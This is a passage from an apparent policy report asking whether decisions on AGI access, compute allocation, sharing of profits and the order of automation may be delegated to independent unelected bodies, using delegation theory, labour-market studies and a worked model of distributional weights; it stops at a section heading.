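# Distributive stakes as a limit on delegating AGI access and deployment decisions to unelected bodies

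## What would be delegated, and why it might not be allowed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Somebody has to decide who may use such a system, when, and with how much computing power. Those decisions make some people richer and others poorer. For example, an accountancy firm that gets the system six months before its rivals can take their clients, which hurts the rivals' staff. Legislatures could make these decisions themselves or delegate them to a body of experts, as many countries have done with interest rates and electricity prices. A common view in political theory is that legislatures should keep these decisions, because officials whom voters cannot remove should not make large choices about who gains and who loses. Anyone who drafts or judges an AI law needs to know how much delegation that view rules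 out.

### Delegation and independence

Delegation is a legislature's transfer of decision-making power to another body, which the legislature can reverse by passing another law. An independent body is a public body whose members are not elected and take no day-to-day direction from elected politicians. Political scientists call these bodies non-majoritarian institutions, and familiar examples are central banks, competition authorities and utility regulators. An ordinary ministry department does not count, however expert its staff, because a minister manages it.

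Independence comes in degrees. Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, describe the degree as a "zone of discretion", meaning the powers politicians hand over minus the controls they keep for steering or reversing the results. Some cases in Majone (1998), *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, show the range. When Germany's Federal Cartel Office forbids a merger, the firms can ask the economics minister to allow it anyway. The minister must first get an opinion from a separate Monopoly Commission, and this public and awkward procedure keeps overrulings rare. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, drew its independence from an ordinary law of 1957, which a parliamentary majority could have changed. The European Central Bank draws its independence from a treaty, and changing its status requires, with minor exceptions,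 the consent of every member state. This arrangement barely fits the definition of delegation, since no single legislature can take the power back.

The oldest explanation for why politicians delegate power is that they don't know enough to write detailed rules or to adapt them as conditions change. Majone thinks this explains less than it seems to. Tax law is as technical as anything a government does, yet elected politicians write it in minute detail, hiring experts where they lack knowledge. The example is directly relevant to AGI because taxation is where legislatures make distributive choices most openly, and they have kept control of it despite its difficulty.

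Legislators also delegate for two less flattering reasons. Agreement gets harder as a bill specifies more exactly who gains and who loses, so they save effort by passing a general law and leaving the details to an agency. They also avoid blame when the details hurt someone. Both motives explain why delegation happens but do little to justify it. They grow stronger as disputes over gains and losses intensify, so legislators will be most tempted to delegate the decisions that, under the common view, they should keep.

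Majone's own main explanation for delegation is that it makes long-term commitments credible. Elections are held every few years, and no legislature can bind the next one, so a government's promises about the distant future have little credibility. This affects utilities more than most industries. A company cannot move a waterworks once it is built, so a politician seeking votes can push prices below the long-run average cost. A company that expects this will not build. Between 1907 and 1922, nearly thirty American states created utility commissions, and some economic historians think the purpose was to stop cities from imposing rules so onerous that companies would stop investing.

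Distance from electoral pressure also protects against smaller temptations. Majone recounts that the first head of the National Rivers Authority, which policed water pollution in England and Wales, resigned, allegedly after a minister pressed him to be lenient with a textile firm near the minister's constituency. If ministers decided who got early access to AGI, they might be tempted to favor local firms in the same way.

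Delegation has a mixed record of delivering what it promises. Thatcher and Stone Sweet report that Kathleen McNamara, one of their contributors, found that independent central banks do not always bring lower inflation, and that western European governments created many of them in the 1990s, when inflation was already very low. In her account, governments copied a form that fitted the economic ideas of the day. Supporters of an AI bill who justify delegation by appealing to expertise or commitment still have to show that the proposed body would supply it.

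The reason for delegating also affects the design. A legislature that wants expertise can keep a veto over the body's decisions and lose little. But a veto defeats the purpose if the legislature wants a commitment that will outlast the next election, because the people it hopes to reassure know that a future majority can use the veto. Thatcher and Stone Sweet find this pattern in Europe, where politicians hand over more discretion when they believe their commitment problem is more acute.

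### Gains, losses and purposes

A distributive choice is one among options that differ in who gains and who loses, whether or not that is its purpose. A town council makes one when it routes a bus down Mill Street instead of Church Street. The shopkeepers on Mill Street will get the customers, even though nobody on the council set out to enrich them.

A policy is redistributive if its purpose or main effect is to move resources from some groups to others. A state pension funded by workers' taxes is an example.

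An efficiency policy can in principle leave everyone better off, for instance by correcting a market failure, where people acting separately miss out on a shared benefit or harm others without compensating them. Traffic lights at a busy junction, for example, make each driver wait a little, but all of them get across sooner and more safely than they would without the lights.

Policies meant to improve efficiency nearly always involve a distributive choice, because they leave some people worse off and usually nobody compensates them. The baker who loses the parking space outside his shop to the new lights is one example. Independent bodies make such choices all the time. Thatcher and Stone Sweet point to European regulators that cut cross-subsidies, under which one group of customers pays more so that another can pay less, and to central banks that put low inflation ahead of reducing unemployment.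 A rule against independent bodies making any distributive choices would abolish those bodies. The view that distributive stakes limit delegation is therefore worth testing only if it is restricted to large distributive choices.

### The argument in three lines

In that form, the case against handing AGI decisions to an independent body is short:

1. Independent bodies may not make large distributive choices.
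2. AGI access and deployment decisions are large distributive choices.
3. So independent bodies may not make AGI access and deployment decisions.

The first premise is the distributive bar, the idea that distributive stakes limit what may be delegated to unelected bodies. Majone and Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposed the tests for delegation that bear on it most directly.

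The conclusion follows from the premises, so an opponent has to dispute a premise or show that a word changes meaning between them. The most likely word is "large". An AGI decision may be large compared with an ordinary licensing ruling but small compared with a change in interest rates, which independent central banks make several times a year. "May not" is also ambiguous. It can mean that delegation would be illegitimate or that a court would strike it down, and a statute can be open to only one of these objections.

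To test whether AGI decisions are large distributive choices, this report first measures who gains, who loses, and by how much. A later step must set how large an effect is too large to delegate. The report also tests the premise that unelected bodies should not make large distributive choices, using political theorists' criteria for delegation, then a formal model that compares politicians with unelected officials, and then current law. Even if both premises hold, somebody must still decide, and the alternatives to an independent body may have worse faults.

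The phrase "access and deployment decisions" is another weak point, because the premise about size could be true of some of these decisions and false of others.

### Four decisions inside "deployment"

Deploying AGI involves at least four decisions: who gets access and when, how to share out scarce compute, who receives the financial gains, and which kinds of work AI takes over first. Different people control each decision, and they use different instruments. The examples below come from today's systems and programmes.

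An access decision settles which people, firms or states may use an AI system, when and on what terms. The natural tool for public bodies is release approval, a permission that a developer must obtain before offering a system, with conditions on who gets access first.

Developers already make these decisions without any such permission. On September 30, 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon and gave the model first to cybersecurity teams it had vetted through its Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Fairwind already had more than 650 participating organisations, including governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technology companies (ENTER.CO, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Members had to use strong login security and limit use of the model to their own security, incident-response or penetration-testing staff.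 They could not resell or share it (Business Today, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*). Google planned to open access next to paying developers and to subscribers to its most expensive consumer plan.

Defenders got a head start for security reasons. Argon can find and repair serious software flaws, so it made sense to let them work with it before attackers could. But Google also built Argon for long legal, financial and software tasks, and every law firm outside the programme had to wait for those abilities too. After the defenders, willingness to pay determined who got access next. Both stages were distributive choices, even though redistribution was not the purpose of either.

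Access also comes in degrees. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) describes Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, which share the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards in biology, cybersecurity and AI research, so what customers receive depends on who they are. Xataka also points out that restricted access protects a developer's competitive lead as well as the public, and that companies choose customers by criteria that no outsider can audit.

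So developers hold most of the power over access, though not securely. In July 2026, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* that the White House had begun to dictate which companies got new models, although an official denied that it approves releases. No specific statute governs how the American executive uses such influence, according to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*.

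One decision that would be delegated is how to divide scarce compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run AI systems. Governments influence who gets it through public compute programmes, which buy or build supercomputers and give chosen users time on them.

The British programme is the AI Research Resource, whose machines include Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The UK government's *AI open access call* offered up to 8 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI. A GPU hour is one hour's use of one of the processors that run most AI. Applicants could ask for anything from 50,000 to 1.4 million hours, so the full budget could support 160 projects of the smallest size or five of the largest, with some hours left over. Whoever allocates the hours must decide how far to favour many small research groups over a few big ones, and that decision has no technically correct answer.

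Ministers and their departments have already made part of the choice. In a policy paper on compute, the UK government promised to steer capacity toward national priorities and to guarantee a share to two of its own bodies, the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit. The Sovereign AI Unit is a £500 million effort to back British companies, and each firm it selects can receive up to 1 million GPU hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. These allocations will matter more as the programme grows, and the UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) records a commitment of £1 billion to expand public capacity twenty-fold in five years.

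In the United States, the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research, runs a pilot called the National AI Research Resource. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that the pilot has supported more than 800 projects since January 2024. In 2026, senators reintroduced a bill to give it a permanent legal basis. The foundation also provided $20 million to build Nexus, a new supercomputer at Georgia Tech. CBS News' *Georgia Tech's new AI supercomputer could help advance medicine* reports that at least 90 percent of its capacity will go to researchers through peer-reviewed applications. If unelected peer reviewers may allocate capacity on a $20 million machine but an independent body may not allocate the compute for AGI, the reason must be the size of the stakes, or that reviewers compare scientific proposals and do not weigh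 scientists against hospitals or start-ups.

Public programmes cover only part of the compute market. Suppliers and customers divide the rest by contract, and large suppliers often prefer long contracts with the largest AI laboratories, according to a Politico report that Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari* relays. Smaller laboratories and companies struggle to get enough compute. A public body that allocates only public compute may end up only partly correcting a distribution that private contracts have already set.

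Deciding **how to share the financial gains** would involve taxes, public funds that hold shares or pay out dividends, and rules about who may own AI companies. Nobody has yet put a full scheme for AGI into practice, but detailed proposals exist.

Bostrom (2025) proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments worldwide. A foreign country's shareholding might be capped at a high level, such as 20 percent. Bostrom compares this with a project owned outright by the United States government, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of the world's people share the gains equally and the rest get nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are about 4.2 percent of humanity, so a national project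 that treated all of them equally and gave foreigners nothing would score about 0.96. Bostrom estimates the coefficient for world share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, and concludes that open investment would be less unequal, even before governments tax the profits and spend the proceeds.

The comparison is useful, but a weak basis for a constitutional choice. The share-ownership figure is Bostrom's estimate, since standard databases do not measure it precisely, and the gap between the two figures is small. The coefficient also does not show who gains. Equal American shares would give a cleaner in Ohio as much as a billionaire in California, while share ownership would favour people who are already rich, whatever country they live in. The comparison also assumes that the national project shares nothing abroad, though a real one could.

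How AGI profits are divided is the decision most firmly in elected hands today, because legislatures hold the power to tax. Company boards and shareholders settle the division before tax. Under Bostrom's model, the company would choose its products, customers and prices. The host government could still block a dangerous deployment, but it would promise never to nationalise the company or impose special punitive taxes on it. This applies the commitment argument for utilities to AGI profits. The promise would give investors more confidence, but it would leave a later legislature less free to change who benefits.

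**Which work AI takes over first.** Translators, radiologists and lorry drivers have a great deal at stake in whether AI takes over their work this year or in ten years. Governments affect the timing through licensing, which controls who or what may drive a lorry or sign a prescription, and through what public bodies buy.

Procurement by the British unit Sovereign AI is a small example. The unit has invited suppliers to find ways to reduce the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and it prefers solutions that support wide-scale adoption. A successful supplier would make agents easier to use in many offices at once. Google also favoured particular fields when it built Argon for software, law and finance.

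No single office sets the order of automation. It results from decisions by professional licensing boards, safety regulators, courts that assign liability, insurers, developers choosing what to build, and thousands of employers comparing the price of a model with a salary. This is a problem for the argument against delegation, because a legislature cannot hand over a power that nobody holds. It would first have to create one, for instance by requiring a permit before AI could replace workers in a given occupation, and such a law would itself be a vast distributive choice. Short of that, the bodies that control access and compute will influence the order of automation as a side effect, for example by changing security work before other work if they give security teams the best model first.

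### The access board

Suppose that a legislature creates an access board by statute. Its members are experts who serve fixed terms, and no minister can give them instructions. The board decides who may use each new AGI system for the first 180 days after its developer finishes it. The board also divides 100 units of public compute among applicants such as universities, hospitals, start-ups and government departments. It cannot levy taxes or decide which occupations employers may automate.

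A similar board has already been proposed. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers what should happen if the United States government took control of AGI development, without recommending that it do so. One of her safeguards is a board of technical experts to which Congress would give binding legal authority over key decisions, above all whether to train a new model or give an existing one wider permissions. The access board would judge danger, as hers would, but it would also choose among users who may all be safe. The distributive bar applies because of this additional task. The statute would also have to settle who funds the board, since proposals for an industry-funded AI regulator invite suspicion.

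The board's two powers, over compute and over access, distribute different kinds of goods. Compute is rival, so if hospitals get 30 of the 100 units, only 70 remain for everyone else. Access to software need not be rival, because a developer can in principle let many people use the same model if there is enough compute to run it. But much of the value of early access comes from excluding others. A trading firm might pay a fortune for 180 days of exclusive use of a new system and very little to receive it at the same time as its competitors. A hospital that wants to treat its patients better, however, loses nothing if another hospital gets the system too.

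The usual reasons for delegation are also fairly strong for access but weaker for compute. Judging whether a system could help someone attack a power grid takes technical knowledge, and 180 days leave little time to pass a bill. Ministers would face pressure to admit favoured firms, and a procedure that survived a change of government would let hospitals and businesses plan for each new release. Expertise is less useful for allocating compute. A panel of biologists can rank twenty proposals in biology, but their training doesn't equip them to decide how many units cancer researchers should get at the expense of start-ups. If they set the number anyway, they are weighing one group's gains against another's.

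## Measuring who gains and who loses

Whether AGI decisions are large distributive choices depends on their incidence, meaning how their gains and losses are spread across groups. Economists routinely estimate incidence for taxes and regulations, and the access board's staff could use the same procedure. They would choose an alternative to compare the decision with, list the groups it affects, and estimate what each group gains or loses. Then they would record how concentrated the losses are and whether anyone can reverse them or compensate the losers. A careless analyst can make a large choice look small at any of these steps.

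### Choosing the comparison

A board that makes no decision is still making a distributive choice, and one it doesn't have to defend, so treating inaction as neutral is a serious mistake. Suppose the board's members cannot agree on who should get a new system first, so they issue no order. If the statute lets the developer sell in the meantime, the customers who pay most get the system first. If the statute forbids release without the board's approval, nobody gets it, and every firm that would have lost clients to an early user is protected for up to six months.

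Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993, already requires American federal agencies to assess "the alternative of not regulating" along with the rules they are considering. In *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, Dudley (2025), who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, credits the order's long life to principles that administrations with very different policies could accept.

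Whether a decision counts as a gain or a loss can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose a hospital would get a new system on day 120 under the developer's own release plan, and the board moves that date to day 30. The hospital gains 90 days compared with the developer's plan, but loses 30 compared with a release to everybody on day 0. Both figures are correct, so a board that wants to look generous and a hospital that feels wronged will each publish the one that supports their case.

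Analysts should measure a decision's effects against what would probably happen without it. For access decisions, that is usually the developer's own plan, which experts could estimate from past launches such as Google's staged release of Argon. But that plan can still be unfair, for example if it serves the highest bidders. Analysts should therefore also compare the decision with equal access, and label this second comparison as a standard of fairness, not a forecast.

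### Listing the groups and following the money

Measuring total employment across a broad group can miss losses within it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, analysed American payroll records and found that total employment in their sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. But workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a steep fall in their employment would barely change the total.

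Lists also tend to leave out people who don't know they have lost. Established firms will write to the access board because they know which clients they stand to lose, but a junior accountant whose ideal employer never advertises a job will not.

Even after an analysis has listed the affected groups, adding up their gains and losses too early can hide them again. In 2019 the Trump administration proposed restricting eligibility for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps poor Americans buy food. Equitable Growth (2023), an American research organisation, objected that the official analysis counted the billions of dollars in lost benefits only as a "transfer" from recipients to the federal government. A transfer does not change the total, because the government gains what the recipients lose. Similarly, if early access to AGI moved $3 million of profit from forty small accountancy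 firms to one big one, the net effect would be zero and the summary would not show the forty firms' losses.

The first recipient of a benefit may not keep it. If the board gives hospitals 30 units of compute, patients may gain through better diagnoses, insurers through lower bills, or owners through higher profits. Who gains most depends on how hospitals compete and who pays them, so a table that lists only the 30 units given to hospitals shows little about the benefit's incidence, meaning who ultimately receives it.

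The price a user would pay for access is also a poor measure. If a head start would let an accountancy firm cut its costs by $2 million and take $3 million of profit from its rivals, the firm would pay up to $5 million for it, though only the $2 million in savings is new wealth. An auction would therefore favour users who are good at taking business from others as well as those who are good at producing more.

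### Recording what kind of loss it is

Two losses of the same total size can do very different amounts of harm. A $10 million loss might be split among ten million customers at a dollar each or a hundred translators at $100,000 each, and only the translators risk losing their homes.

Losses also differ in how long they last. If the board gives a university fewer units this year, it can make up for it next year, but it can't easily undo a 180-day head start that let a firm win and keep a market. A graduate who misses the usual entry point into a profession may also struggle to get in later, because employers fill later vacancies with people who have experience.

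Compensating the losers requires money and a list of who they are. The access board cannot tax, so it could offer at most extra compute or earlier access next time, neither of which is much use to a translator who loses work. The legislature would have to provide any cash. An analyst who calls a loss "compensable" should therefore say who would pay and whether they have agreed to.

People in equally threatened jobs may also differ in how well they would cope with losing their jobs. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first* reviews work by Manning and Aguirre on which demographic groups and places are most exposed to AI and, separately, which are more likely to adapt if jobs go. Counting only exposed jobs would overstate the losses of people who can adapt easily and understate those of people who can't.

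### What the labour-market evidence shows

Most of the measurement so far concerns the effects of generative AI, not AGI, on work. In theory, AI could raise or lower employment, because it can replace workers by automating their tasks but can also increase demand for workers by making them more productive. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from economists at the French finance ministry, concludes that studies cannot yet determine the net effect, because too little time has passed and firms' adoption of AI remains modest.

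The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tracked the same ADP clients, which together had 3.5 to 5 million employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to large language models. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent after November 2022, while employment in the other three grew by about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed groups therefore ended up 19 percent lower relative to the other groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), which is the paper's headline gap. In the data to July 2025, the gap was 15 percent. The researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

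Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay did not diverge in the same way.

AI's contribution to the gap is much less certain. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations with similar shares of graduates. In the sample they used for this test, the shortfall between the most and least exposed groups fell from about 18 percentage points to 9, and the remaining shortfall was only marginally significant. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may hurt them because it does the kind of work that degrees prepare people for, in which case controlling for education also removes part of AI's effect. The most and least exposed occupations had also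 diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is wider in ADP's records than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have estimated a causal effect.

Researchers at the Banque de France and a research centre at the business school HEC found a similar pattern in hiring. They used a language model to score how far AI could perform or assist the work of more than 1,500 occupations. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 percent in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. That gap of 20.8 points compares with 3.8 points among people over 50. Hires of all kinds fell by 22.1 percent in exposed occupations and rose by 1 percent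 in the least exposed, so firms had not simply moved young people onto temporary contracts.

The French figure of 28 percent is larger than the American 19 percent, but the two aren't directly comparable because Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted people in jobs, while the French team counted people starting them. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that permanent contracts also ended 23 percent less often among young people in the most exposed occupations. A firm with a hundred young employees that used to hire ten and lose ten a year would now hire about seven and lose about eight, so its headcount would hardly change.

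The French team also surveyed about 6,000 firms, nearly 600 of which reported using AI intensively in early 2026. Hiring of young people had fared worse at those firms than at others since late 2022, but Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports no significant difference in total employment. The researchers measured AI use only in 2026, long after the hiring gap appeared, so they can't show that AI came first. Higher interest rates, a correction in the technology sector and the spread of remote work all held back hiring in the same years.

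Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased separations. It examined labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 and compared recent hiring with its long-run range. For workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate in jobs with low exposure to AI fell from 4 percent in the six months before November 2022 to 3.3 percent in the six months before August 2026. In jobs more vulnerable to replacement by AI, it fell from 3.2 to 3 percent, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Hiring therefore fell more in the less exposed jobs, the opposite of the American and French findings. Statistics Canada's earlier paper *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) also found that employment generally grew whatever a job's exposure.

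The estimates disagree partly because of their comparison groups. Each compares young people in exposed jobs with young people in other jobs, who did well in the United States, slightly badly in France and very badly in Canada. Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, found that the weakness in Canada's youth labour market is concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20 percent by mid-2026. Teenagers seldom work as programmers or bank analysts, so including them probably lowers the hiring figure for low-exposure jobs and could hide damage to graduates in exposed ones. The headline American figure leaves out everyone under 22.

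The starting date also matters. Hiring in Canada's coding-intensive jobs had been above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, so its later fall from 2.5 to 1.9 percent may not be an effect of AI. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the Canadian study, suggests that firms hired too many programmers during the pandemic and were still adjusting. The same explanation could account for some of the 42 percent fall that the French team found in permanent hires of young developers and software engineers.

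The data also differ. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so it may exaggerate the national effect. Labour force surveys cover all kinds of employer but include few people in any one age group and occupation. The evidence is mixed even within Canada. Bank of Canada researchers found that since 2019 it has become harder for unemployed people to find work in highly exposed occupations, although workers in those occupations are no more likely than others to lose or leave their jobs.

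The studies agree that AI has not yet caused mass dismissals. It has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, by an amount somewhere between very little and the headline figures. This loss is small for the whole economy but possibly serious for the people who bear it. It is also unusually hard to compensate, because there is no list of the people who would have been hired, as there is of people made redundant.

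Well-off households may also be among the losers. Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute estimated in its central scenario that AI could displace 7 percent of current jobs, and that middle- and higher-income households could be particularly exposed, according to The Journal's *AI is ‘likely’ behind some slowdown in youth employment in Ireland*. A board that slowed automation to protect workers might mainly protect well-paid ones.

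### Whether to steer the order of automation

If the order in which AI takes over work affects who loses, a government might try to change the order. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz give the main economic argument for doing so in *Steering Technological Progress*. If a government could tax winners and pay losers at no cost, it should encourage whichever technology produces most and then share out the proceeds. Because real taxes and benefits waste some money and miss some losers, a technology that produces less but leaves low-paid workers better off can be the better choice.

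In an invented example, tool A gives a warehouse's owners $14 million and costs its workers $4 million in wages, for a net gain of $10 million. Tool B gives owners and workers $4 million each, for a net gain of $8 million. To leave workers as well off under A as under B, the government would have to deliver $8 million to them. If that costs the owners $8 million, they keep $6 million, so A is better for them and no worse for the workers. If each dollar delivered costs the owners $1.50, they pay $12 million and keep only $2 million, so B is better. The owners do equally well under either tool when each dollar delivered costs them $1.25.

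In *The Wrong Kind of AI?*, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo give another reason to think that markets choose too many tools like A. They argue that automation hurts workers most when the machine is only slightly better than the person it replaces. The worker loses the task, and the gain in productivity is too small to create much demand for labour elsewhere. Firms adopt such machines anyway if the tax system taxes equipment less than wages. Acemoglu has also argued, with David Autor and Simon Johnson, for developing AI that helps less specialised workers take on expert tasks.

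The closest thing to a test in the payroll data is a comparison of how people use AI in different occupations. Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, classifies conversations by whether they automate a task or help a person do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment for the youngest workers fell in occupations where automating use was common. When they included both kinds of use in one calculation, employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automating use. Use that helped people do their tasks was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40.

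This supports the idea that the type of AI matters, but it does not show that a government could change the outcome. People may use AI to automate data entry but only to assist with management because the two jobs consist of different tasks. If so, a subsidy for software meant to assist data-entry clerks might leave them no better off.

The first argument against steering is that these effects are hard to predict. The same tool can help a senior lawyer and replace a junior one, and a tool that doubles each worker's output can raise employment if customers want much more of the product, or cut it if they don't. Delay also harms the people a tool would help. Holding back automated diagnosis to protect radiologists, for example, would make patients wait, including poor patients who have no other doctor. If only one country slows automation, its firms may lose business to competitors abroad.

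Dudley argues that past economic regulation often benefited organised interests at the expense of less powerful and more diffuse ones. Radiologists and lawyers, for example, would be far better at lobbying for protection from automation than call-centre staff. The guidance American agencies now follow sets a particularly demanding burden of proof for controls on entry into employment or production, with exceptions for health and safety and for managing common resources. Requiring firms to get a permit before automating an occupation would be very close to such a control.

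Korinek and Stiglitz accept a further limit that matters especially for AGI. As technology reduces the value of labour, steering becomes more useful at first, but less useful past some point, because protecting wages achieves little once human work is worth little. Governments then have to rely more on redistribution. If AGI takes over most intellectual work, taxes and benefits, which an access board does not control, will matter more than the order in which occupations disappear.

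### What early access, compute and profits are worth

There is very little evidence on what a head start is worth, and the best recent figures cover adoption instead. Genre and Parpais (2026) report a Banque de France survey from the spring of 2026 in which 31 percent of firms using generative AI said they had already seen productivity gains. If most users have yet to notice a gain, 180 days of exclusive access might be worth little to a typical firm. But AGI should be easier to use profitably than earlier systems, and the few firms able to use it at once could gain a great deal.

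Some evidence suggests that early leads persist. Banque de France (2026) found a correlation of 55 percent between how widely firms in a country had already invested in AI and how widely they planned to invest next, which is consistent with widening gaps between countries. Large firms are also ahead in Ireland, where The Journal reports that 57.3 percent of them used AI in 2025, compared with 16.8 percent of small firms. But rich countries and large firms may keep investing simply because they have more money. The access board can't infer from either figure what would happen if it gave a small firm the system first.

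Compute is easier to price. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU hour, the Sovereign AI Unit's full award of 1 million hours would save a firm $2 million in rental fees. The award is worth more to a firm that cannot rent enough hours at any price. It may be worth less to the public than to the firm that receives it, if that firm would have done the same research anyway. Public programmes often publish counts of hours and projects, but these do not show which of these cases applies.

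A board could produce better evidence itself. It could score applications for compute and later compare projects just above the cutoff with those just below it, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. For access, it could draw lots among equally safe applicants to decide who gets the system in the first month and who waits until the third, then compare the two groups' profits, prices and hiring. A legislature could require these comparisons in the statute. They would cost little relative to the sums involved, although applicants who lost the draw would object.

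Financial gains are the best documented, since tax authorities and share registers record who received them. It is less clear who would bear the cost of redistributing them. A tax on an AI company's profits might fall on its shareholders, or the company might pass part of it on to customers through higher prices or to staff through lower pay. Economists can study which of these happens, but legislators have long set profit taxes without a settled answer.

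### Putting a weight on each dollar

Even with perfect measurement, the board would still have to choose who gains. In a hypothetical example, three regions with average incomes of $80,000, $40,000 and $20,000 apply for the board's 100 units of compute. Each unit yields $5 million in the richest region, $4 million in the middle one and $3 million in the poorest, and each region keeps its own gains. Giving all the units to the richest region yields $500 million, while splitting them equally yields $400 million.

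If every dollar counts the same, the rich region should get everything. Many people would object that an extra dollar does more good where incomes are lower. Economists express this with a distributional weight, a number saying how much a dollar gained by one group counts against a dollar gained by another. The usual formula is

w = (y / y₀)^(−ε)

where *y* is the group's income, *y₀* is a reference income, and *ε* is an elasticity that sets how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. At an elasticity of 0 all dollars count equally. At 1, a dollar counts half as much to someone with twice the income.

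With the poor region's income as the reference, the three weights are 4^(−ε), 2^(−ε) and 1. Write *x* for 2^(−ε), so that the rich region's weight is *x*². The equal split is better when

(100/3)(5x² + 4x + 3) > 500x²

which simplifies to 10x² − 4x − 3 < 0. That is true when *x* is below about 0.783, or equivalently when the elasticity is above about 0.35. At that point a dollar in the poor region counts about 1.6 times as much as a dollar in the rich one.

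| Who gets the 100 units | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.35 | Elasticity 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich region | 500 | 308 | 72 |
| Middle region | 400 | 314 | 152 |
| Poor region | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Equal split | 400 | 307 | 174 |

*Weighted gains in millions of dollars, counting a dollar in the poor region as 1.*

Because each extra unit yields as much as the last, the weighted total is always highest when one region gets everything, so the equal split is never the best of the four allocations. The total is highest when the rich region gets everything if the elasticity is below about 0.32, the middle region if it is between about 0.32 and 0.42, and the poor region if it is higher. Changing the elasticity by about 0.1 could therefore move the entire supply of compute from the richest region to the poorest. In practice, yields would fall as a region received more units, so the best allocation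 would shift more gradually, but it would still depend heavily on the weight.

Better data on yields would shift these thresholds, but the choice would remain. For example, if each unit in the rich region yielded $6 million instead of $5 million, the equal split would be better than giving that region everything only if the elasticity were above about 0.53.

The United States government briefly had an official elasticity for weighting costs and benefits by income. On November 9, 2023, the Office of Management and Budget issued a revised version of Circular A-4, its main guidance to agencies on regulatory analysis, along with an explanation of the changes (OMB 2023). The revision let agencies weight costs and benefits by income, using an elasticity of 1.4. At that value, a dollar in the poor region counts about seven times as much as one in the rich region, and the equal split easily beats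 giving the rich region everything.

Equitable Growth had welcomed the option when it appeared in the draft. Dudley objected that parts of the draft seemed designed to steer results toward the administration's preferences. She thought regulatory analysis should measure each alternative's efficiency and leave officials to consider its distributional effects separately. E&E News' *Trump’s 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp* reports that President Trump ordered the revision withdrawn on January 31, 2025, in the same order that told agencies to cut ten rules for every new one. The Office of Management and Budget returned to the 2003 version in February, about fifteen months after replacing it.

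Defenders of expert weights could argue that the figure of 1.4 rests on evidence, but evidence alone cannot settle the weights. Economists estimate how quickly money loses value to people as they get richer by studying how they save and how much they pay to avoid risk, and an independent board could keep these estimates up to date. These estimates concern how one person values money at different levels of income. Adding up gains across people requires a separate judgement about whether everyone's welfare counts equally or the worst off should have priority. Using no weights also involves this judgement, because it sets the elasticity at 0.

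The board's economists can estimate the yields and report that the equal split beats giving the rich region everything once the elasticity passes 0.35. But choosing the elasticity means deciding how much weight to give poorer people's gains, and knowing more about compute would not help the board decide that.

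## Applying the tests from political theory

Political theorists have proposed tests for whether an unelected body may make choices such as how much weight to give to gains for poorer people. Most of them depend on the difference between finding the best means to a goal and choosing who benefits.

### Majone's line between efficiency and redistribution

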